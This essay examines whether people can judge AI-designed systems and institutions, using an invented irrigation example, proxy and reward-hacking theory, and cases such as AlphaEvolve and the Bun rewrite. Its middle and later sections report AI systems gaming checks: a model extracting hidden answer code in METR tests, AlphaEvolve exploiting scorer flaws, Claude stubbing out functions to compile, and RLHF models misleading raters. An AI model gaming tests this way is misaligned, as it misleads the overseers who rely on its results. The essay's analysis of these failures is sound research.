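# Delegating the design of systems and institutions to AI: can people judge goals they could not have specified?

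## What is handed over when an AI designs something?

Engineers ask AI systems for circuits and computer programs, architects ask them for floor plans, and some governments have begun to use them to help draft rules. In each case the AI produces a design, which is a plan for an object, a program or an institution that will go on working after people adopt it. A bad rule for sharing water, for example, does harm every summer until somebody changes it, whereas a wrong answer to a question does harm when somebody acts on it.

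A design's objective is what the people asking for it want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has put it into words. A specification states the objective explicitly, and precisely enough for people to test designs against it or for a computer to search for the design that scores best. A specification rarely matches the objective exactly. For example, a family ordering a house can specify three bedrooms and a budget, but they also want the house to be pleasant to come home to, which the contract doesn't cover.

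Where the specification is incomplete, people often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the objective in ordinary cases. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a stand-in whose scores correlate positively with those of the true objective across the situations produced by some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. Average speed is a proxy for short commutes in this sense, because faster traffic goes with shorter journeys when people drive as they usually do. This correlation may not hold for unusual driving, which a controller may produce when it learns to maximize average speed. If commuters then fare worse than under typical human driving, the paper calls the result reward hacking, meaning success on the proxy at the objective's expense.

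The evaluator is the person or group whose judgement determines whether a design goes ahead. Recognition means telling that a design is good by seeing or trying it, without having stated beforehand what would make it good.

Much AI training already relies on people's ability to recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor write a formula that scores it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It gives each clip a number, and for two clips with numbers r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal numbers give a probability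 of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. The agent then practised using the reward model's numbers as its score, which a computer can supply for thousands of hours of practice, more than any person could sit through. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic version in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model until its answers score well. Lambert describes the method as a response to "hard-to-specify problems" and calls the reward signal "at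 best a proxy objective". The reward model approximates the raters' judgments, which are themselves a proxy for what makes an answer good. The method relies on the intuition that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, though this is disputed for hard tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that some newer methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF is also now only one part of a model's later training, alongside training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

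### Three situations

How much people hand over to an AI designer depends on what they can still check. An engineer who wants an amplifier can specify how strongly it should amplify, how much power it may draw and how much space it may take up. A simulation program can then calculate those figures from the plan of any candidate circuit. The engineer delegates the search for a design but can still judge the result, even without understanding why the winning circuit works. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, calls this kind of test functional correctness and recommends it wherever a task allows it. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor must return 5 for the numbers 15 and 20. Huyen contrasts this with writing a good essay, for which nobody has such a test because nobody has a definition of "good".

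A floor plan falls between the amplifier and the essay, because only part of what makes a layout acceptable can be written as rules that a computer can apply. At the software company Autodesk, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026, *FLOORA*) trained small language models to lay out whole floors of apartment buildings. The rules require that rooms stay inside the building's outline, do not overlap and together fill the floor, and that enough of the flats reach a minimum size. An early version of the model, trained only on artificial plans, often produced architecturally weak layouts, with poor circulation, badly placed cores (the shafts for stairs and lifts) and awkwardly proportioned flats.

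So the researchers brought in practising architects. For each building outline the model drew four plans. The architects rated each plan on a five-point scale, ranked the four, and then corrected the one they had ranked highest. This produced 10,000 corrected plans for the model to imitate and 90,000 pairwise preferences for training a reward model. The final score adds the two kinds of judgement together:

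R = λ · tanh(R_RM / α) + Σ λᵢRᵢ

R_RM is the reward model's prediction of the architects' preference, the Rᵢ are the scores on the written rules, and the λs are weights. The tanh function keeps the reward model's output between −1 and 1, because the rule scores have fixed limits and the raw output, which has none, could outweigh them. The formula represents the whole situation fairly well, with the stated part on the right and the recognised part on the left. In human evaluations against much larger general-purpose models, people chose FLOORA as the best in 89.3 per cent of cases. They were judging drawings, and a flat can disappoint people who liked its plan, but an architect has seen enough finished buildings to learn a lot from a drawing.

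Institutions are harder than either. The effects of a pension scheme or a system of water rights take decades to arrive, so there are no results to look at when the choice has to be made, and the people who live under the institution may come to want different things because of it. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that if economic institutions help to form people's preferences, then anyone who takes those preferences as fixed, as economists long had, can neither predict accurately what a new institution will do nor evaluate it coherently. When the choice is made, the evaluators can neither state the full objective nor recognise a design that meets it.

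### The river basin and four ways to go wrong

An invented example helps separate the difficulties. A thousand farms draw on one river, and the farmers ask an AI to design rules for sharing it, including who may open which gate, how much each farm may take in a dry month, and who pays for repairs. They name two aims, a good harvest and a low running cost. They also care about their willingness to cooperate with one another, such as by clearing a blocked channel together or letting water past to farms downstream in a drought, but they do not mention this to the AI. Each of the three stands at 2 units today on a made-up scale where higher is better, so a cheaper system scores higher on cost. The farmers are the evaluators, and the rules take effect only if they approve them.

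Suppose the AI proposes automatic gates. A computer opens and shuts them, a contractor repairs them, and the farmers no longer need their yearly meeting. Harvest and low running cost both rise above 2, but cooperation falls below 2. Four separate failures could lead the farmers to approve this design.

They may be unable to state the aim of preserving cooperation, because cooperation has always been there and nobody thought to ask for it. A design that eliminated cooperation would score no worse on the two aims they listed. A short list of aims is not guaranteed to be safe, even though it gives the AI a narrower job. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected score on the proxy can never lower the expected score on the true objective, and shows that leaving terms out does not usually produce such a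 proxy. If the AI may choose among all possible ways of acting, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only when either the proxy or the true objective rates everything alike. The theorem does not show how often a short list does damage in practice, or how much.

Even if the farmers had put cooperation on the list, they might not have foreseen the effect, because an automatic gate doesn't look like a threat to good relations between neighbours. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes a real case like this in Nepal in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*. She and her colleagues compared 183 irrigation systems run by farmers with 48 run by government agencies. Most of the agency-run systems had steel gates and cement-lined canals. Yet 53 per cent of the farmer-run systems delivered adequate water predictably to the farms at the far end of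 the canal, compared with 11 per cent of the agency-run systems. Systems with permanent headworks, the structures that turn river water into the canal, performed worse than systems without them.

Ostrom cautiously attributes the gap to labour. Farmers have to rebuild traditional headworks repeatedly, and those near the top of the canal are too few to do it alone. They need help from the farmers at the bottom, who therefore have a say in how the water is divided. Permanent headworks save this labour, so the farmers at the top can water their own fields thoroughly before letting any water past. The comparison allows for size and slope, but it is of existing systems and not an experiment, so other differences between the two groups may account for some of the gap. Ostrom also does not blame engineering in general, since lining the canals helped the farms at the far end. But an evaluator who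 approves a gate because it saves work is likely to miss that the work gave other farmers bargaining power.

False persuasion is a different problem because it can happen even when the farmers ask the right question. Suppose they ask whether the lowest farms will get enough water in a dry year, and the AI convinces them with a well-argued but wrong forecast that they will. Training on human ratings, as in RLHF, could make this more likely, since it rewards whatever raters approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were correct hardly more often, but people approved their output more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and by 18.3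 on the programs.

Those figures are in dispute. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reward model was never given the text that the questions were about. The model in training was given so little of it that in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases it could not have worked out the right answer. Training under those conditions can teach a model to sound right, but has little chance of making it more accurate. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and also moved to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent in training and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. How strongly ordinary training brings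 out that incentive remains an open question, and the original percentages are weak evidence on it.

In the last failure, the design changes the values by which people judge it. Thirty years on, the farmers' children have grown up with the gates. They think of water as something allotted by a meter, few of them miss the meetings, and when asked, they say the rules are good. Bowles likens the process to picking up an accent, which people seldom do on purpose. He cites an experiment in which less than four hours of assigned tasks shifted people's attitudes on matters far removed from the tasks, such as family and way of life. He concedes that the evidence for most of the effects he describes would not convince a confirmed sceptic.

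AI researchers have raised similar worries. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging an AI system by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that passes by shaping what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing them. It also compares eight definitions of good behaviour that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either tends to permit unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The farmers' children may have lost something or outgrown it, and their approval cannot settle which because it comes from the values in question.

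### Why people delegate anyway

Despite these problems, the farmers might have an AI draw up the rules instead of doing it themselves, partly to save time and money. Huyen notes that people often turn to AI because human experts are too expensive, too slow or out of reach, and a basin with a drought coming may not have two years to wait for a commission of hydrologists and lawyers.

Scale is another, since 1,000 farms form 499,500 pairs, and in principle any pair can come into conflict over water. No committee will go through them all, but a computer can at least simulate a dry season for every farm under a proposed rule, then do the same for ten thousand other rules.

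Some of those rules will be ones that no human would have found. For many people this is the strongest attraction, because limiting the search to what a committee might have thought of gives up much of the benefit of searching by machine. But it also makes the rules harder to evaluate. Evaluators know a neighbouring valley's rules from experience and have some sense of where such rules go wrong, but that experience is of little help in judging an unfamiliar scheme. Huyen compares judging a system more capable than oneself to a student having to mark the teacher's solution.

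## Why can the objective not be written down in full beforehand?

The farmers in the river basin could try to protect themselves by writing a longer brief that includes cooperation and whatever else they can think of before the drought arrives. This would help, but some obstacles would remain however long they worked on it.

### Contingencies that nobody wrote down

Economists and lawyers who study contracts met this problem before AI researchers did. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare such a contract to a perfect reward function and argue that people routinely cannot write either. A reward function is the formula that scores an AI's behaviour in training. One of their examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for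 $200. This seemingly complete agreement leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop.

Some gaps in an agreement exist because nobody can imagine every situation. People leave others because thinking them through would take more effort than it seems worth, or because no court could verify the facts, such as whether an upstream farmer let water past as early as he could. Parties who expect to know more in a year may also leave gaps on purpose, preferring to renegotiate then or to let a judge settle the matter. Incompleteness is therefore often a sensible choice that better drafting would not remove.

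Adding every measurable aim to the objective may even make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economics of incentives, in which a school pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers then spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. By the same reasoning, farmers who cannot measure cooperation might be wise not to ask the AI for the largest possible wheat harvest.

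AI systems have found gaps of this kind for years. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system circled the targets that gave points without finishing the race. In June the testing organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of a far more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

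The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if METR discards them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

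Some of this behaviour broke explicit rules, so a fuller specification would not have prevented all of it. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. But a model that exploits a bug can produce an output that passes the test as written, and then somebody has to look at what the model did and decide that it hasn't done the task.

### Problems whose statement already contains a solution

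Unlike the buyer of the peas, people making public policy may not know what they want until they have some idea of the remedy. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call a problem tame if the task is clear and people can tell when they have solved it, as with solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves. They call a problem wicked if it has neither property, and they count nearly all public policy questions as wicked, from the route of a freeway to a change in a tax rate.

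Their main example is poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may lie in a weak economy or in workers' lack of skills. Someone who decides that skills are the cause has already decided to do something about education, and must then ask which part of education is at fault. Each more exact statement of the problem also specifies the cure more exactly. The same happens on the river. If the lowest farms run dry because the canals leak, the farmers need cement. If the upper farms take too much, they need gates or penalties, and if everyone grows thirsty crops, they need different seed. By asking for rules to share the water, the farmers have already chosen among these causes.

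Rittel and Webber argue that in optimisation, a computer can search for the best plan only after somebody has decided which plans are allowed, what constraints they must meet and how to measure performance. Making those decisions is the wicked part of the problem, and in their view it very likely matters more than the search, which AI has since made much easier.

But people work with partial descriptions and revise them, so Rittel and Webber go too far in claiming that describing a wicked problem in enough detail would require a list of every conceivable solution. An AI could help with the revising, because it can draft fifty sets of rules in an afternoon, and farmers may find out what they object to by reading them.

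Drafts on paper do not replace experience, though. Rittel and Webber point out that nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then it has changed many lives and cost a great deal of money. They also warned in 1973 that computerising an administrative process may cut costs but make the organisation harder to restructure, partly because the people who control the information may resist changes to their role. The contractor who runs the automatic gates would be in that position.

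### Aims that may match nothing in the world

Even if the farmers agreed on the problem and foresaw every contingency, they would still face a difficulty that John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, describes in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about the world itself and not only about their evidence of it. A farmer who wants her neighbours to trust one another wants real trust, not just good survey answers, but she has to infer it from what people say and do. Wentworth calls such a quantity a latent variable, meaning one that is part of a person's model of the world but that nobody observes directly. Most of what people value is of this kind, and an AI has to work out what in the world, if anything, each of these variables refers to.

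Sometimes nobody can check, even afterwards, whether people got what they wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave a name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The customer would care whether the name was there but might never find out.

In other cases there may be nothing to check. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want people to believe they are. An AI cannot make ghosts happy if there are none, and it isn't clear what would count as doing what this person wanted. The same difficulty can arise with institutions. Older farmers may insist that the river keep its natural flow. If people have dammed and diverted it for five centuries, a hydrologist may find that "natural flow" has no single meaning. It could be the flow before the oldest dam or the flow that would exist today without farms, and each would lead to different rules. An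 AI that understands the river better than the farmers do may find nothing that matches their request, but if it adopts their understanding instead, it will make their mistakes.

Wentworth doesn't think this is true of every concept. Even an alien could recognise the pattern that people call a tree, because knowing one tree helps to predict others. A reviewer of the post adds that people's picture of the world changes as they learn, and that their values might be defined in a way that applies to many possible pictures. This makes the problem less of a paradox, but the AI still doesn't know which flow the farmers would mean if they knew the river's history.

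### Values without a common scale

A specification that a computer can optimise usually produces one number for each design, so whoever writes it must decide how much cooperation is worth a tonne of wheat. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in the New Statesman (2021) that this misunderstands values. In her view, AI treats values like lengths or weights, but no single scale of units can measure both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn child.

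People can rank things without a common unit. The farmers can be sure that a few extra tonnes are not worth a feud, although they have no unit for feuds. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues, more controversially, that in hard choices two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par".

Her argument has two steps, which the river basin can illustrate. Suppose the farmers compare the automatic gates with a plan that keeps the yearly meeting, and after long discussion judge that neither is better. If the two plans were exactly equal, one extra tonne of wheat a year from the gates would make the gates better. But the farmers may reasonably still say that neither is better, in which case the original plans were not equal.

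This leaves the possibility that nobody can compare them at all. To rule it out, Chang starts with a version of the meeting plan that is plainly worse than the gates, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the real plan. Chang holds that no step so small could turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so the real plan must be comparable with the gates too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits vagueness, as in the puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does.

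Elson's objection does not show that a single number is enough. When a formula scores two designs, either one score is higher or the scores are equal, so it cannot represent a pair that is on a par or incomparable. A defender of formulas has to argue that hard choices only reflect ignorance, and that one of the farmers' two plans really is better or they are exactly equal. Chang rejects this. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics all rest on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and that this assumption is wrong in all three fields.

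The farmers could keep their aims separate and ask the AI for every design that no other design beats on all of them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which optimise several objectives this way are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. The list would include some designs that are truly hard to choose between, but it could also include one that gains a single tonne of wheat by destroying all cooperation. Wang adds that having a person in the loop is not enough in many settings. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a British government research grant for Chang's current work on an alternative. Even if that work succeeds, the farmers would still have to make the hard choices themselves.

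### What an omission costs

An incomplete specification would matter less if designs that scored well on the stated part usually did well on the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under some conditions they do not. In its model, the state of the world consists of several quantities, and people want more of each but can tell the AI about only some of them. The quantities draw on shared resources, so raising one leaves less for the others, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The AI keeps raising a score that increases with every quantity it was told about and leaves out the others, until the score is as high as the resources allow.

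Their first theorem states that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted quantity ends at its floor. If cooperation were still above its floor, even an AI with no hostility towards it could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and spending the freed resources on the harvest. That state could therefore not have been final.

In the river basin, let a be the harvest, b low running cost and c cooperation. Suppose that the true value to the farmers is

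V = ln a + ln b + ln c

where the logarithms make each extra unit of something worth less than the one before. The basin has 12 units of money, labour and attention to divide, so a + b + c can be at most 12, and c cannot fall below 0.01. Today each quantity stands at 2. The AI knows only about a and b and maximises the proxy ln a + ln b.

| State | a | b | c | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
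| Today | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| Cooperation halved | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Best for the proxy | 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| Best for the farmers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

The first four rows show one path the AI might take. At the start only 6 of the 12 units are in use, so the AI can put the rest into the harvest and running costs without reducing cooperation, and the farmers gain a great deal. Once the spare units are gone, it can raise the proxy further only by reducing cooperation. The proxy then rises by only 0.36 while the true value falls by almost 5. Farmers who judged the AI by its early results would have had good reason to trust it. They would also never see the best design if designs were chosen by proxy score, because that design scores lower than the one in the second row.

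Whether the farmers end up worse off depends on the floor, the lowest level cooperation can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it may not even be bad for an omitted quantity to reach its minimum. If cooperation could not fall below 1, the AI would stop at the third row, where the farmers are still much better off than today. They end up worse off only if the floor is below about 0.23. The second theorem gives the condition under which a low enough floor makes the loss arbitrarily large, whichever quantities people leave out. Loosely, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The example meets this condition because the farmers lose another 0.69 of true value each time cooperation halves, while each halving frees less and less for the other two aims.

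The assumption about shared resources is also questionable. In Ostrom's account of irrigation in Nepal, the harvest depended partly on cooperation, because the farmers maintained the headworks together. An AI that understood this would preserve as much cooperation as the harvest required, but no more. The theorem therefore fits best where goods only compete for resources, and it overstates the danger where a good left out of the objective helps to produce one included in it.

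Adding to the list brings its own risk, because people may list a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but must then wait a very long time to earn it again. If the proxy also gives one-twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate stage, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever. Similarly, farmers who tried to protect cooperation by rewarding the number of meetings might get many meetings but little cooperation.

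### Can something else fill the gaps?

Lawyers deal with incomplete rules by using standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, and leaving courts to apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why this works among people. In their example, a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room under a contract that mentions only boxes. When a vase later stands in the way, she walks round it. She knows that breaking it could mean paying for the damage or losing future work, and she might also feel ashamed. Law and custom add terms to the contract that neither side wrote. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such terms, so it knocks the vase over.

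They conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult these outside norms. They think writing the norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they do not propose it. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover.

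Today's language models have learned a lot about law and custom from text, and one might well warn the farmers about losing the yearly meeting. But a model that knows a norm may not act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used strategies that its tasks disallowed. Courts also apply standards only when somebody brings a case. A court can decide whether a farm took an unreasonable amount of water in August, but nobody is likely to sue because neighbours have slowly stopped talking to one another.

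An AI could not learn the full objective just by watching what people do, either. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour is consistent with many different sets of values, because people act on their estimates of the world and only on what they can affect. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers she will never influence, and nothing she does will reveal it. The farmers' habit of clearing the channel together every spring is also ambiguous. They may love the company or simply need the water, and whether to install the gates depends on which explanation is right.

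An AI would therefore have to extrapolate, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The paper argues that human values have a generative structure, which offers some hope of predicting the unseen ones from a limited sample. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the starting point, denying that people's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function or that preferences adequately represent what they value. Even if de Font-Reaulx is right about the structure, the farmers would still need a way to tell whether the AI had extrapolated correctly.

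The most promising reply is to let the AI stay uncertain about its objective and keep asking people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system that is still estimating its objective may value human correction, because correction improves the estimate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, asking achieves nothing without further assumptions, since the AI might do enormous damage before the first question, and the safest policy is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the AI reduces an omitted quantity only in order to raise a listed one. People then tell it to pursue whichever quantities currently add the most value per unit of resources, and update the list as the situation changes. This guarantees improvement as long as some quantities matter more than others, the AI changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond, and it does not interfere with their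 responses.

When the spare resources run out in the second row of the table, a little more harvest is worth 1/5 per unit and a little more cooperation 1/2. The farmers should then tell the AI to stop pursuing the harvest and restore cooperation, which would take them from 3.91 towards 4.16. But to give that instruction, they must notice that cooperation, the one thing they failed to mention, is now what they lack most. The proof assumes they can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that keeps everything the farmers didn't mention exactly as it was. Such an AI would stop safely at the second row, but they expect that protecting such a large and unknown set of things will remain difficult.

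The AI can't be relied on to raise the matter either. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but people won't rank those worlds lower for it unless the AI already considers it important enough to show. The AI may then learn only that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news. Farmers could likewise answer every question about flow rates and repair bills truthfully and never be asked about the meeting. Answers can also contain errors, which a search for high scores may exploit. The speed condition is also hard to meet for an institution. Sensors can report the water level every hour, but neighbours may not fall out of the habit of helping one another until the gates have been running for ten years.

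## How are AI-designed machines, programs and proofs checked?

The farmers have trouble stating their objective and would have to wait years to see whether a design met it. People who design machines, programs and mathematical objects, like the engineer who wants an amplifier, can often put most of their objective into an automated test.

### Propose, score, repeat

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is built around such tests. The user describes a problem in words and supplies a simple first solution in code, along with a program that scores solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that follows. A language model receives some of the better solutions so far, plus any advice from the user, and writes variations on those solutions. The scoring program runs and scores each variation, and the highest-scoring ones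 become the starting material for the next round.

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but no triangles or loops of four links. A scoring program can count the links and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape. AlphaEvolve usually writes a program that searches for a network, rather than proposing one directly. It lets the program run for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best network found. These search programs are often hard to interpret, but people can judge the network without understanding them. Fifty points form 19,600 groups of three, and a computer can check every group for a triangle almost at once.

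Google DeepMind announced its AI system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and reported testing it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in roughly 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. It also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. Anyone can check the arrangement by computing the distances between the spheres. This check proves that 593 spheres fit, but it doesn't settle whether 594 would.

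Google also uses AlphaEvolve's designs in its own business. A rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule is short, readable code, so engineers can also inspect it. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips. These are the company's own reports. Google DeepMind said the altered version of an earlier circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the right results.

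A scoring program can have gaps like any other specification. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some flaws arose where the scoring program replaced a condition that must hold everywhere with one that a computer can test. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero, the program might check it at a thousand points, and AlphaEvolve might find a curve that dips below zero between two of them.

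The best score for guiding a search may also differ from the objective. In one problem, the researchers wanted an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting contacts, presumably because it also rewarded near misses. This was safe because they could still check the final arrangement against the exact definition. A proxy does less harm when it only guides the search and people use a stricter test to decide what to accept.

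The researchers needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. Their 67 problems came from the mathematical literature, so other mathematicians had already done much of the work of stating them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. They worked out what to ask for partly by looking at the system's results.

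### Chips and detectors

People can measure a physical object designed by AI if they can afford to make it. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University used deep learning to design wireless chips for millimetre waves, the high-frequency signals used in some 5G equipment. The chips combine ordinary circuits with structures such as antennas and signal splitters, according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The method is called inverse design because it starts from the performance engineers want and works back to a layout.

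The chip layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the system, described in a study dated 30 December 2024, designed in hours what would have taken people weeks. The group also made some of the chips, according to Fudzilla, and Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* shows one in Sengupta's laboratory. An engineer can therefore test a chip by sending a signal through it and measuring the output, even if she can't make sense of the layout. In August 2025 Princeton University announced that Sengupta would lead a $10 million government and industry effort to automate more of this work.

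Gravitational-wave detectors are much harder to try out. They use laser light to detect tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole mergers, and the largest have arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues used an AI system called Urania to search a vast space of possible layouts. They published the 50 best as a "detector zoo", and by their calculations the unorthodox designs significantly outperform those of human experts.

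All of this happened in simulation. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing observatories, but only after successful testing. Hanks writes in The Debrief that many of the tricks in the designs remain baffling. Krenn says that the task of humans is now "to understand what the machine has done". His group needs that understanding more than Sengupta's does. When a chip is cheap to make, researchers can measure whether it works without explaining why, but physicists will want to know why a detector should work before anyone pays for it.

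A simulator can also leave out something that matters, and a search may then favour designs that score well because of the omission. The pressure to search faster may add to this risk. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), a follow-up from Krenn and others, describes training a neural network to predict the results of slow physics simulations, and reports that this preserves accuracy. Researchers who adopt the method would still be wise to run the full simulation on the winning designs, for the same reason that they check a network of points against the exact rules.

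Critical bugs reach the first manufactured chip in more than 85 per cent of hardware projects, even though verification takes over half the effort, according to slides from a computer architecture group at Stanford University that cite a 2024 Siemens survey. The group expects AI-driven design to make this worse because it shortens design times and produces more bugs. Engineers can prove that a chip has certain properties, but someone must first specify them. The group generates common properties from templates and is working on using AI to help write those specific to one chip. An engineer would then have to judge the AI's choice of properties as well as its circuit.

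### A program with an original to copy

Software developers can test a program thousands of times a day, and they sometimes have a complete example of what it should do. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, was such a case. Its developers had written it in the language Zig, and mistakes in releasing memory kept causing leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is an insider's account.

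About 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had let through, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice.

The final change added more than a million lines. Sumner read many of them alongside the original code but relied heavily on the existing tests. Bun's developers had written these in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks.

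Claude sometimes satisfied an instruction without doing what Sumner wanted. When he asked it to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. By the time he accepted the translation, the new version had passed every test on all six platforms, and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running.

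Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and failed after it. In one, Claude copied a step that sat inside a safety check. Zig always performs such a step, but Rust removes the whole check, including the step, from the version that users receive. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some projects exceeded the new limit.

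The developers have fixed all 19, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has. The translation is also in wide use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. On this evidence the translation was a success, and the tests were a large part of the reason. But the Zig program already showed how the Rust program should behave in most respects. Developers of a new kind of program have no original to work from, so they have to write tests for behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

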